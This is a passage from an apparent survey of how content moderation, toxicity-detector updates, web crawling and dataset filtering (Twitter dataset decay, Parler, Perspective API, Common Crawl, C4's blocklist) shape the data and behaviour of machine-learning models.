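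These probes show only that a trace is present. An embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, and a program that sorts animals may ignore the ones related to compression. To test whether the traces changed predictions, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by finding the labelled images with the most similar embeddings and taking their category. They varied how compression was related to the categories:

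- If every image had the same compression, it could not affect the result, so this served as the baseline.
- If each labelled image had a random compression setting, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline.
- If the test image shared its compression with all the wrong categories and not with the right one, the most sensitive encoders became much less accurate.

Giving the test image the same compression as the right category also had a strong effect, this time making the encoders look better than they were. An easily detected trace therefore did a lot of harm when it was related to the label and little otherwise. The third arrangement is deliberately extreme, because the researchers had to know the right answer for each test image to set it up. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects than compression, and the interpolation method used in resizing mostly had no effect.

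The researchers took their own photographs to test the camera's effect because, unlike compression, the camera can't be changed after a picture is taken. They photographed each of 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with a smartphone and an older digital camera. They then gave each encoder one photograph from a pair and had it find the other among a set of distractors.

The encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder was almost perfect when the distractors came from the other type, but found the right match less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. In its errors, it had placed a photograph of a different object closer to the first photograph than one of the same object taken with another camera. This is stronger evidence than the probe, because the subject was the same in both pictures and the camera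 changed the answer.

The older cameras dated from 2014 or earlier, and nearly all the phones from 2018 or later. In a photo archive that covers both periods, the type of camera would partly indicate the date. A search starting from an old picture might then favour other old pictures. A classifier might also learn to link a category with old cameras if most of that category's examples came from the earlier years.

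Caption-trained encoders were generally the most sensitive, and those trained on images alone were the least. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was because developers of image-only encoders usually alter colours and blur images at random during training, which teaches the network to ignore such differences. They tested this by training a caption-based encoder with and without these alterations. The alterations greatly reduced the traces of processing and their effect on classification, but reduced the camera traces less consistently. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder from Google, was trained without heavy alterations and still retained less information about compression than some other encoders.

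It is unclear how well this remedy would work on mammograms. Random blurring could make a model less sensitive to a software upgrade that sharpens the image, but it could also remove the fine detail the model may need to detect small calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of breast cancer.

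## Content moderation on social platforms, 2018 to 2026

Social platforms remove posts and suspend accounts under rules that they often revise. These rules and the way a platform enforces them can affect a machine-learning model in two ways. They determine which posts remain when researchers collect training data. They can also supply the labels, when developers train a model to predict what moderators will remove or to match the scores of an automatic toxicity detector.

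To trace a model's behaviour back to moderation, a study would have to show that a change in the rules changed the data, and that this in turn changed a model trained on the data. It would also have to account for changes in slang and news events, which can make a model outdated even if moderation stays the same.

### How shared datasets shrink

For years, Twitter's terms allowed researchers to share large datasets only as lists of tweet IDs. Anyone reusing a dataset had to download the text again, and Twitter returned only tweets still on the site. A tweet posted in 2016 and downloaded in 2021 had therefore remained up through five years of moderation. In the earlier notation, the selection rule s_t depends on the date of the download as well as the date of the post, so a new moderation rule can change the record of earlier years.

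In the first large study of these losses, *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) collected 147 million tweets about 30 events in real time between 2012 and 2016, then tried to download them all again in May 2016. Of these, 81.4% were still available. Details such as follower counts had changed, but the text showed no statistically significant difference, and Zubiaga concluded that it was still largely representative. However, the test compares average word counts across the whole vocabulary, so it could easily miss a loss concentrated in the words of one group.

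Later data on more contentious topics had larger losses. For *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) drew datasets on various topics from the Internet Archive's live 1% sample of Twitter, which keeps tweets that later disappear from the site. Elmas then tried to download the same tweets from Twitter in October 2021. Of the 3.48 million random tweets from 2020 that served as a control, 61% were still available. The figure was 70% for tweets about the iPhone and 15% for tweets about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory.

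The control tweets were less than two years old, but they had disappeared at twice the rate of Zubiaga's, some of which were four years old. Twitter may have become stricter in the meantime. The collections also differ in that Zubiaga's tweets were about particular events, while the control set was a random sample.

Moderation was the largest cause of the missing tweets that Elmas could trace. Account suspensions accounted for 54% of them, deletions by users for 34%, and accounts made private for 10%. These shares varied by topic, and suspensions accounted for only 15% of the missing tweets about the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

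A likely cause of the QAnon losses is Twitter's suspension of 70,000 accounts that promoted the theory, announced in January 2021. Elmas downloaded the tweets only once, nine months later, so the figures don't separate these suspensions from other removals. But the missing tweets tended to contain supporters' slogans, while the surviving ones more often contained the phrase "conspiracy theory". A model trained on the later download would therefore learn mostly how critics wrote about QAnon.

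Removing the promoters raised the share of tweets classed as hate speech in the QAnon dataset by 5.4 percentage points, perhaps because many promoters had written in a positive tone and their critics had not. In most of the other datasets the share fell, but by no more than 4.3 points. Someone who checked only the share of hate speech could miss that one side of the argument had largely disappeared.

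The losses also shifted the political balance. Elmas estimated users' leanings from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −5 to +5 with Republicans on the positive side. The average for the control set moved from 0.15 to −0.23, which shows that a later download contains a different mix of people. The estimates covered only 15% of the control tweets, and they do not show whether Twitter treated similar posts differently according to their politics.

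In a collection of 2.6 million tweets about immigration, 45.6% of those depicting immigrants as threats remained, compared with 65.5% of those depicting them as victims. If the two groups had started out equal in size, there would now be about 70 threat tweets for every 100 victim tweets. If Twitter had removed tweets at random within each group, only the groups' proportions would have changed (label shift), and a classifier would mainly need recalibration. But suspensions remove all of an account's tweets at once, so the remaining tweets in each group may also differ from those lost.

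### Hate-speech datasets

Hate-speech datasets are especially vulnerable to moderation because platforms try to remove hate speech. One of the most widely used, created by Waseem and Hovy in 2016, has about 16,900 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) warned that such collections shrink over time and become less reliable for repeating earlier work.

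*A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) found that 45.6% of the tweets in a group of hate-speech and bias datasets had become unavailable. Losses were greatest among the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection. The study attributed 1,920 unavailable entries to suspended users and only 38 to deleted tweets. A classifier trained on the remaining tweets would have few examples of racism to learn from, mostly ones that Twitter had missed or tolerated.

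Targets of hate speech can also disappear from the data. *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018) found that both instigators and targets were more likely than general Twitter users to have had their accounts suspended or deleted, instigators most of all. A dataset of conversations can therefore lose the targets' replies as well as the attacks.

Dataset developers sometimes permanently remove tweets that have become inaccessible so that everyone works with the same set. *EveTAR* (2017), a collection of Arabic tweets for testing search engines, began with 590 million tweets. When its developers found that about 40% of the tweets in an early labelled set were inaccessible, they removed every account they could no longer reach, which left 355 million tweets. This made later tests comparable, but it also fixed the selection as of December 2016.

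### A published result that did not survive

Küpfer (2024) checked 16 datasets from political-science papers in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* to find out whether such losses matter for research results. On average, 78% of tweets were still available in the ten datasets on ordinary topics, compared with 36% in the six on sensitive topics such as hate speech, terrorism and disinformation. The average publication year was 2020 for the papers in both groups, so age is unlikely to explain the difference.

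Küpfer then tried to repeat a study by Kim of violent political tweets around the 2020 US election. Kim had shared the IDs of 215,923 tweets, but in November 2022 Küpfer could download only 35,552 of them (16.5%). Suspensions accounted for an estimated 53% of the losses. The surviving tweets were distributed differently over time from the original set, particularly around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

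One of Kim's main findings also disappeared. Kim had used a regression to estimate how often violent tweets mentioned a politician, given the politician's gender, party, office and number of followers. Women were mentioned more often than comparable men in the original data, but the estimated difference was close to zero in the surviving tweets. The estimate for senators shrank to 11% of its original size.

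Küpfer partly repaired the result by resampling the surviving tweets to match the original proportions by party and gender. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimate for women no longer differed significantly from Kim's, although it was much less precise. The repair depended on the original proportions, which Kim had published. A team with only the surviving tweets would not know them. Küpfer's paper gives conflicting accounts of whether tweets mentioning women or men were more likely to disappear, so the direction of the losses is less clear than their effect on Kim's finding.

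After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the site reinstated Donald Trump's account, Küpfer downloaded the dataset three more times, the last in March 2023, expecting more of its tweets to be available. The share available did not change significantly. Relaxing a platform's rules does not necessarily restore what its earlier rules removed from a dataset.

### Parler's stricter rules

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, originally removed little content. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Apple and Google dropped it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back online the following month with stricter rules, which gave researchers an unusually clear change to study.

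An earlier project had randomly chosen 4 million of Parler's 13.25 million users and collected about 99 million of their posts up to 11 January 2021. In *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025) tried to collect the same users' posts from after the site returned. They obtained 17.4 million posts from 432,654 users, dated between February 2021 and January 2022.

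They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an automatic detector that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. They counted scores below 0.5 as 0 and averaged the results for each day. To allow for news events that might make people angrier on every platform, they used Twitter as a comparison, with 24.2 million tweets from before the change and 9.7 million from after it. Their method, difference-in-differences, fits the equation

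Y = β1·T + β2·P + δ·T·P + ε,

plus a constant. Here Y is the average score, T is 1 for Parler and 0 for Twitter, and P is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The coefficient δ is the change on Parler minus the change on Twitter.

| Perspective score | Parler's excess over Twitter before (β1) | Change on Parler relative to Twitter (δ) | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.106 | −0.081 | 77% |
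| Severe toxicity | 0.117 | −0.057 | 49% |
| Profanity | 0.069 | −0.069 | 100% |
| Threat | 0.161 | −0.041 | 26% |
| Insult | 0.148 | −0.082 | 55% |

Every kind of toxicity that the researchers measured fell substantially. It is harder to tell whether the same people became more polite, because the later data contain only about 11% of the 4 million users. Some of the missing users had deleted their accounts, changed their names, made their accounts private or stopped posting, and the researchers could not tell whether Parler had suspended any of them. Deletion can't explain most of the missing users, because 94% of the original 13.25 million accounts still had a valid profile.

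Kumarswamy and colleagues present the result as a change among existing users. But they describe selecting the earlier posts for the regression only by date, not by whether the same users posted again later. If the earlier posts include those of users who didn't post again, part of the fall in toxicity may be due to the more toxic users leaving or going silent.

The comparison with Twitter also assumes that Twitter's moderation did not change at the same time, but Twitter suspended the QAnon accounts in January 2021 too. If the suspensions made Twitter less toxic, the method would understate the fall in toxicity on Parler. The paper also attributes a spike in the scores to the appointment of a special counsel to investigate Donald Trump, but that appointment came in November 2022, ten months after the data end. The spike must have had another cause, so the researchers' account of outside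 events is less reliable than it looks.

The fall matters more than its cause to anyone training a model on Parler posts. The mix of linked sites also changed. Links to the video site Rumble rose from about 165,000 to 744,000, while links to YouTube's main address fell from 2.5 million to 226,000. The share of links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites fell, but links to other questionable sources became more common. The US election had dominated the earlier posts, so some of these changes may reflect the news.

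### Closed interfaces and looser rules, 2023 to 2025

A platform can also change a dataset by cutting off the people who collect it. In June 2023, Twitter closed the interface that had given academics free access to its full archive of public tweets. Küpfer reports that the paid replacement cost $5,000 a month. Twitter also cut the number of full tweets a researcher could share from 50,000 to 500 a day, all of which had to be still online. Reddit restricted free access to its data in the same year.

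Research on social media has since moved away from Twitter, though the closure may not be the main reason. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined 2,139 contributions to a leading conference on social media. Twitter appeared in the title or abstract of 45.7% of contributions from 2012 to 2016, but only 24.8% from 2022 to 2026. Mentions peaked in the earlier period, so the decline probably began before 2023. Mentions of Reddit rose from 1.2% to 15.4% between the same two periods, despite its own restrictions. A mention does not mean that a study used the platform's data.

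Access can also fail without any announced closure. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) reports that an attempt in August 2021 to download 47,297 Twitter conversations again through the academic interface returned only nine. All nine were incomplete, including one with 15 of 2,464 possible replies. Most of their missing replies were still visible on the website, so moderation cannot explain their absence. Anyone who measures deletion by downloading tweets again needs to check for this kind of fault.

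Some platforms now require researchers to delete content from their datasets once it is no longer available on the platform. According to Küpfer, TikTok tried to make users of its research interface refresh their data and make these deletions at least every 15 days. Under such a rule, even a dataset collected live eventually resembles one downloaded later, because the removed content is missing from both.

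In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful content. Posts that moderators would previously have removed could now stay online and be collected. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that platforms more broadly have reduced their moderation staff, loosened their rules and restricted researchers' access to data since 2024. The paper does not measure how these changes affected any training dataset. Restricted access makes this harder to measure, because doing so would require posts collected live both before and after the change.

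### Hate-speech classifiers and changing topics

Platform rules can also reach a model through its labels. A model learns these rules most directly when it is trained to predict which posts will disappear. Zubiaga cites several attempts, most of which reached an F1 score of only about 0.2. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were in fact deleted with the share of deleted posts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. One attempt reached 0.45, but on data in which 23% of tweets had been deleted rather than 3%. The label also combines different kinds of deletion, since a tweet may disappear because a moderator removed it or because its author regretted a spelling mistake.

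Hate-speech classifiers usually learn from human labels instead, and these can become outdated even if no platform changes its rules. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tested this on five datasets in four languages. They compared a random split of each dataset with a chronological split, which used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. Both splits kept the same proportion of abusive posts. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes and multiplied by 100, for language models that the researchers trained further on each dataset. They used RoBERTa for the English datasets and BERT for the others.

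| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Founta, English | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Sanguinetti, Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Pereira, Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Jiang, Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The losses were generally larger in datasets that covered more time. Jin and colleagues attribute them to changes in topics and language. This is plausible, since each research team labelled its own dataset under a single scheme and did not take labels from a platform's rules. The Chinese dataset is an exception, with almost no loss over eight years. It covers only sexism, and the researchers suggest that a narrower range of topics may make a model less sensitive to time.

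The drop on the Waseem and Hovy data may understate the effect of outdated training. The researchers also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model that they did not train on any of the datasets. It scored 71.5 on the chronological test set and 64.3 on the random one, so the newer posts were easier for this model. If they were also easier for RoBERTa, outdated training must have lowered RoBERTa's score by more than the 17 points in the table, but posts that are easy for one model may be hard for another.

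Changing topics are therefore a serious alternative to moderation as an explanation for a model's decline, but these tests do not completely rule out moderation. Jin and colleagues had to download the Italian tweets again to get their dates, and ended up with 3,962 of the original 6,928. They also removed duplicates, so deletion does not account for all of this loss. Even so, years of moderation had already filtered the posts used to measure changes in language.

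### Silent updates to the Perspective API

Researchers can separate changes in language from changes in labels by scoring the same text with a toxicity detector at two different times. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched one such detector, Perspective, as a free service in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

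Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector, never fully matched its public definition of a toxic comment, which had two conditions: the comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw's labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of them. Jigsaw also retrained the detector without version numbers or a full list of changes.

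In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how these updates changed Perspective's scores for RealToxicityPrompts. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Researchers give the openings to a language model to see whether it responds with toxic text. Perspective had scored the dataset by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues used it to score the dataset again in February 2023.

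The number of toxic openings, those with a score above 0.5, fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The dataset was built with 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale, but the top quarter now had only 5,228.

Every sentence was the same in 2020 and 2023, so new slang or events in the data cannot explain the fall. Only the labelling rule, h_t in the earlier notation, had changed. Jigsaw may have had good reasons to retrain the detector, since slurs and their meanings change. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the 2020 labels would predict that 22% of the openings are toxic, while the 2023 version of Perspective would label 12% toxic. The stricter standard makes the old model overpredict, which is the reverse of the earlier coding example.

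Updates to Perspective, the toxicity detector, also changed the ranking of language models on HELM, a benchmark that then covered 37 models. HELM scored each model's output when it added the model and kept that score, so different versions of Perspective had graded models added at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, only about six months after the benchmark began, the share of toxic responses changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because the share of its responses rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had similar scores, so a small change in the detector could move a model many places.

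Changes to a toxicity detector can make a new method appear better than it is. This can happen when researchers score their own method with the current detector but copy older methods' results from earlier papers. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, but the score fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. They recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a model. If those scores change, the earlier models need rescoring too.

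This will soon be impossible with Perspective, which will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record for later comparison. They published identification numbers rather than the texts, so users will have to find the texts, and some social-media posts may already have disappeared.

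Models can also preserve an old version of Perspective because researchers have used its scores to label training data. They have then used Perspective to grade the resulting models, so a model that has learned Perspective's mistakes will do well on the test. Hartmann and colleagues list several known mistakes, including flagging African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often.

### From a rule to a trained model

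The studies cover different parts of the path from a rule to a model's behaviour.

| Study | Change in the rules | Change in the data | Change in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmas | Known for QAnon: Twitter's suspensions in January 2021 | Measured | Not tested |
| Küpfer | Not isolated | Measured | Regression results changed |
| Kumarswamy and colleagues | Known: Parler's return in 2021 | Measured | Not tested |
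| Jin and colleagues | None | Topics and language changed | Classifiers did worse on newer posts |
| Pozzobon and colleagues | Unannounced updates to Perspective | Labels changed on identical text | Rankings changed, but not the models |

None of these studies follows a change in moderation rules through the data and into a trained model. Pozzobon and colleagues come closest, but they changed how they graded existing models rather than training new ones on each set of labels. Their evidence also concerns an automatic detector, whose updates need not match any platform's rules.

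Researchers could run a more direct test on the immigration tweets that Elmas used. The original researchers collected these tweets live and labelled a sample by how each one portrayed immigration. A new study could train one classifier on all the labelled tweets and another on only those that survived, then test both on the same set of live tweets. A third classifier, trained after removing the same number of tweets at random, would show how much of any difference came from having less data. Attributing the rest to a rule would still require knowing which tweets Twitter had removed under it.

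### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires new labels and retraining. Some newer models instead take a written policy as input along with each post and predict whether the post breaks it. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) work this way. In principle, a moderator can change the definition of harassment by rewriting a few sentences.

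This makes the labelling rule visible, which it was not in Perspective. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that it leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its detector. A score is reproducible only if researchers record the exact policy and model. OpenAI's separate moderation service has the same problem as Perspective, because it uses 13 fixed categories and a model name that always points to the latest version.

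Jin and colleagues tested how well OpenAssistant could identify abusive text from a one-line instruction, without training examples. On the newest tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, it scored 71.5, better than RoBERTa's 66.3 but below the 74.7 of a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 hate-speech datasets. On the ten-day Founta dataset, it scored only 70.8, compared with 91.4. OpenAssistant is now an old model, and a one-line instruction gives much less information than a full policy, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate newer systems are. They do suggest that avoiding outdated labels helps most when a dataset covers a long period, and that labelled examples are still valuable when little has changed.

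A model that is given a written policy to apply can also reproduce old rules. It learned the meaning of words such as "harassment" from text written under earlier policies, and may apply that meaning when a new policy is vague. To check this, researchers could label the same posts under both the old and new policies, then see which labels the model's output matches when it is given each policy. The posts would need to be collected as they are published, because many of those on which the policies disagree may be missing from a later download.

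## Crawlers and text filters, 2019 to 2026

Several organisations share the decisions about what people may post on the open web and what outsiders may collect from it, whereas on a social platform one company makes both decisions. A language model can learn from a web page only if all of these organisations let the page through. Web pages provide most of the text in most training sets, and their largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has released copies of them since 2008.

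### From web page to training set

A page usually goes through six steps:

| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Site owner | Which pages crawlers may visit, as stated in the site's robots.txt file |
| Crawling | Common Crawl | How many pages to fetch from each site |
| Text extraction | Common Crawl or the dataset's builders | Which parts of a page count as text |
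| Filtering | The dataset's builders | Which languages, wording and quality to accept |
| Deduplication | The dataset's builders | Which copy of a repeated page to keep |
| Sampling | The model's developer | How often each source appears in training |

In the earlier notation, extraction is part of the measuring process g_t, because two programs can extract different text from the same page. The other steps make up the selection rule s_t.

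The crawler's settings also affect what it records. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a talk by one of the organisation's engineers, reports that the crawler requests pages from a data centre in Virginia, with English set as the preferred language. A multilingual site may therefore send it the English version of a page. English accounted for 46.6% of the pages in 2022, and Nagel lists these settings among the reasons why that share may be too high.

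Deduplication can change the age of the text in a dataset. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, compared ways of choosing among near-identical documents. A small language model averaged 60.5 on benchmarks when older sources had priority and 58.9 when newer ones did. For the open dataset RedPajama, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024, *RedPajama*) worked from the newest crawl to the oldest and marked the older copies as duplicates. Two teams that start from the same crawls can therefore end up with versions of a page from different years.

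### How Common Crawl divides its fetches

An average monthly crawl captures about 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl can't fetch them all, partly because it waits at least five seconds between requests to the same site. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality to decide how many pages to take from each domain. The harmonic centrality of a domain v is

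H(v) = the sum, over all other domains u, of 1/d(u, v),

where d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A domain with no path to v adds nothing. If three domains link directly to v, ten more are two links away and 30 are three links away, the score is 3 + 5 + 10 = 18.

Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, an older measure that Google made famous, and the formula suggests why. In a network of 100 million domains, a domain that most others can reach in four links scores about 25 million. A spammer who registers 10,000 new domains and links them all to one shop adds only 10,000 to the shop's score.

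Under this ranking, according to Nagel, the crawler could list up to 35 million addresses for a top domain in 2022, but only 1,000 for one that was new or ranked below 64 million. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) warns that because the crawler prioritises frequently linked domains, it is less likely to include those of digitally marginalised communities, and that the result is not a representative sample of the web.

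The way crawling is allocated among hosts (individual named sites, such as blog.example.com) also has little to do with the kind of text that model developers want. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, studied the allocation from inside Common Crawl. For each of 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter. The rank correlation was −0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. It was also slightly negative in five other crawls between 2021 and 2024.

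The correlation is close to zero partly because coverage varied little: on most hosts, the crawler had already fetched nearly all the pages it had discovered. But there was no sign that it covered better hosts more fully. The median share of high-quality pages was 20% on the least-covered hosts and 4% on the almost fully covered ones.

Ostendorff also simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of a set of pages. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier used to judge quality. A crawler that knew each host's quality in advance would have collected four to eight times as many. Ordering by centrality also reduced the number of top-level domains, such as .uk or .jp, from 422 to 223. The live crawler spreads its budget more widely than the simulated one, so it may lose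 fewer domains.

"Quality" here means only a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, and these predictions vary between classifiers. The classifier used to build the DCLM dataset gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while one of NVIDIA's classifiers scored English hosts higher, at 0.49 to 0.37. Some apparent differences in page quality therefore come from the choice of classifier.

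Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them and then crawling the best hosts more deeply. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. If Common Crawl adopted this, its crawls would contain more of the text that today's classifiers score highly, even if the web itself did not change. Ostendorff warns that languages and regions with low scores could lose coverage. The study did not train any language models, so the effect on their behaviour is unknown.

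### The seed list and the missing documents of 2014 to 2017

Common Crawl has changed how it chooses pages at least twice. Until 2012 it used its own crawler and PageRank. From 2013 to 2016 it worked mainly from seed lists (lists of addresses to visit) donated by the search engine blekko. It then switched to harmonic centrality.

The blekko period may be visible in RedPajama, whose second version covers 84 crawls from 2014 to 2023. Weber and colleagues noticed a sudden drop in unique documents from crawls between 2014 and 2017, and they believe a different seed list explains it. They did not test this, but Nagel's history of the crawler makes it plausible. In those years Common Crawl fetched the donated addresses without adding the links it found, so successive crawls probably returned to many of the same pages.

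Other causes may have contributed. The team removed duplicates starting with the newest crawl and working backwards, so an old crawl kept only documents that did not appear in any later one. That alone should produce a gradual decline towards the earliest crawls, but not a sudden one. The crawls of 2014 to 2016 were also much smaller before deduplication, up to ten times smaller for German.

The change affected which pages entered the crawls as well as how many. Common Crawl had hoped that blekko's data would help it avoid spam, pornography and pages built to attract search engines. After it began directing the crawl itself, its October 2017 crawl collected 56 million pages from a spam network, 1.5% of the total. It then limited how many subdomains it would visit per domain. In late 2018, according to its release notes, it was looking for new addresses through sites in the 60 million highest-ranked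 domains.

It is hard to tell how much of any later difference between crawls came from such decisions. Russian fell from 9.3% of pages in 2018 to 5.9% in 2022, while Chinese rose from 5.0% to 6.9% by 2020 and then fell to 4.7%. These changes could reflect the web, the crawler or both. Common Crawl publishes counts of addresses, sites and languages for every crawl, but Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that such figures do not model what the crawler samples from.

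### Reddit votes as a quality gate

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019. To train it on cleaner text than Common Crawl offered, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, roughly the number of votes in favour minus those against. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents.

Reddit users who voted on links were selecting training data without knowing it. They might have voted for a link because it was funny or because they agreed with it. A page that nobody had shared on Reddit could not be included.

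Those votes also affected the training data for GPT-3, the model OpenAI released after GPT-2. An enlarged version of WebText made up 22% of the training mixture. Another 60% came from Common Crawl pages that OpenAI had selected because they resembled its reference collections, which included WebText.

OpenAI never released WebText, so other researchers built an imitation, OpenWebText, using the same kind of Reddit links. Weber and colleagues used OpenWebText, books, Wikipedia and pages that Wikipedia cites as examples of good writing for a classifier that scored the English documents in RedPajama's second version. A page from 2023 can therefore get a lower score partly because it differs from what Reddit users liked before 2020. RedPajama's users can choose whether to filter by this score, but they cannot tell from it how much depends on Reddit because it combines all four sources.

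### The word blocklist in C4

Google's C4, another early and widely used dataset, began with a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Its builders removed very short pages, lines that did not end in punctuation, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

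In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The list reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 430 for the rest. A rule that rejects a page for a single listed word is more likely to reject long pages, because they have more chances to contain one.

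In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual content. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among pages containing the identity terms that the researchers checked, those with terms for sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

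The researchers then used a statistical model of dialects to classify the documents:

| Most likely dialect | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets and census data, so it may be less reliable on ordinary web pages. It also identifies patterns of language rather than who wrote the text. Even so, classification error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

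The blocklist is not the main reason these dialects are rare in C4. African American English makes up only 0.07% of the finished dataset, and restoring the deleted pages would raise that to about 0.11%. Most of the scarcity must come from the web itself, the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model. The language detector is an obvious candidate, since it might give text in a minority dialect a lower probability of being English, but the study did not test this.

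C4's filtering has continued to shape later datasets. The first RedPajama dataset contains 175 billion tokens of C4, and the second records how many blocklisted words each document contains. When Parmar and colleagues assembled their own training data, they revisited every address in C4 and downloaded the pages that still existed. This gave them newer text, but from pages that Google had selected with its 2019 filters.

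Dodge and colleagues expect models trained without minority dialects to perform poorly on them, but did not train one to test this. They did compare the text in C4 with the answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a language model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

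This gap was smaller in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles, so a crawl with a different mix of sites could contain a different association. But the researchers acknowledge that the match between the text and the model is only a correlation.

### Telling the datasets apart

If filters leave distinctive patterns in a dataset, it should be possible to tell which dataset a text came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested this on seven open datasets made from Common Crawl. They trained a small neural network (160 million parameters) on 160 million tokens from each dataset and evaluated it on 8,192 new documents from each.

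Datasets made in similar ways should be the hardest to tell apart. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all went through similar simple filters and deduplication, yet a neural network assigned 74.8% of documents to the right dataset, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five datasets, accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

People found the task much harder. Two machine-learning researchers looked at some examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 50 new documents from each by source. They were right 63% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the network. The comparison is a little unfair, since the network was trained on 320 million tokens and the researchers had seen only a few documents.

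To find out what the network was using, Mansour and Heckel had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the text from C4 and FineWeb, then trained the network again. Guessing would be right half the time in each test.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence in the same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten with more freedom | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
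| Original wording without line breaks, lists or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| Counts of each word, ignoring order | 63.5% |

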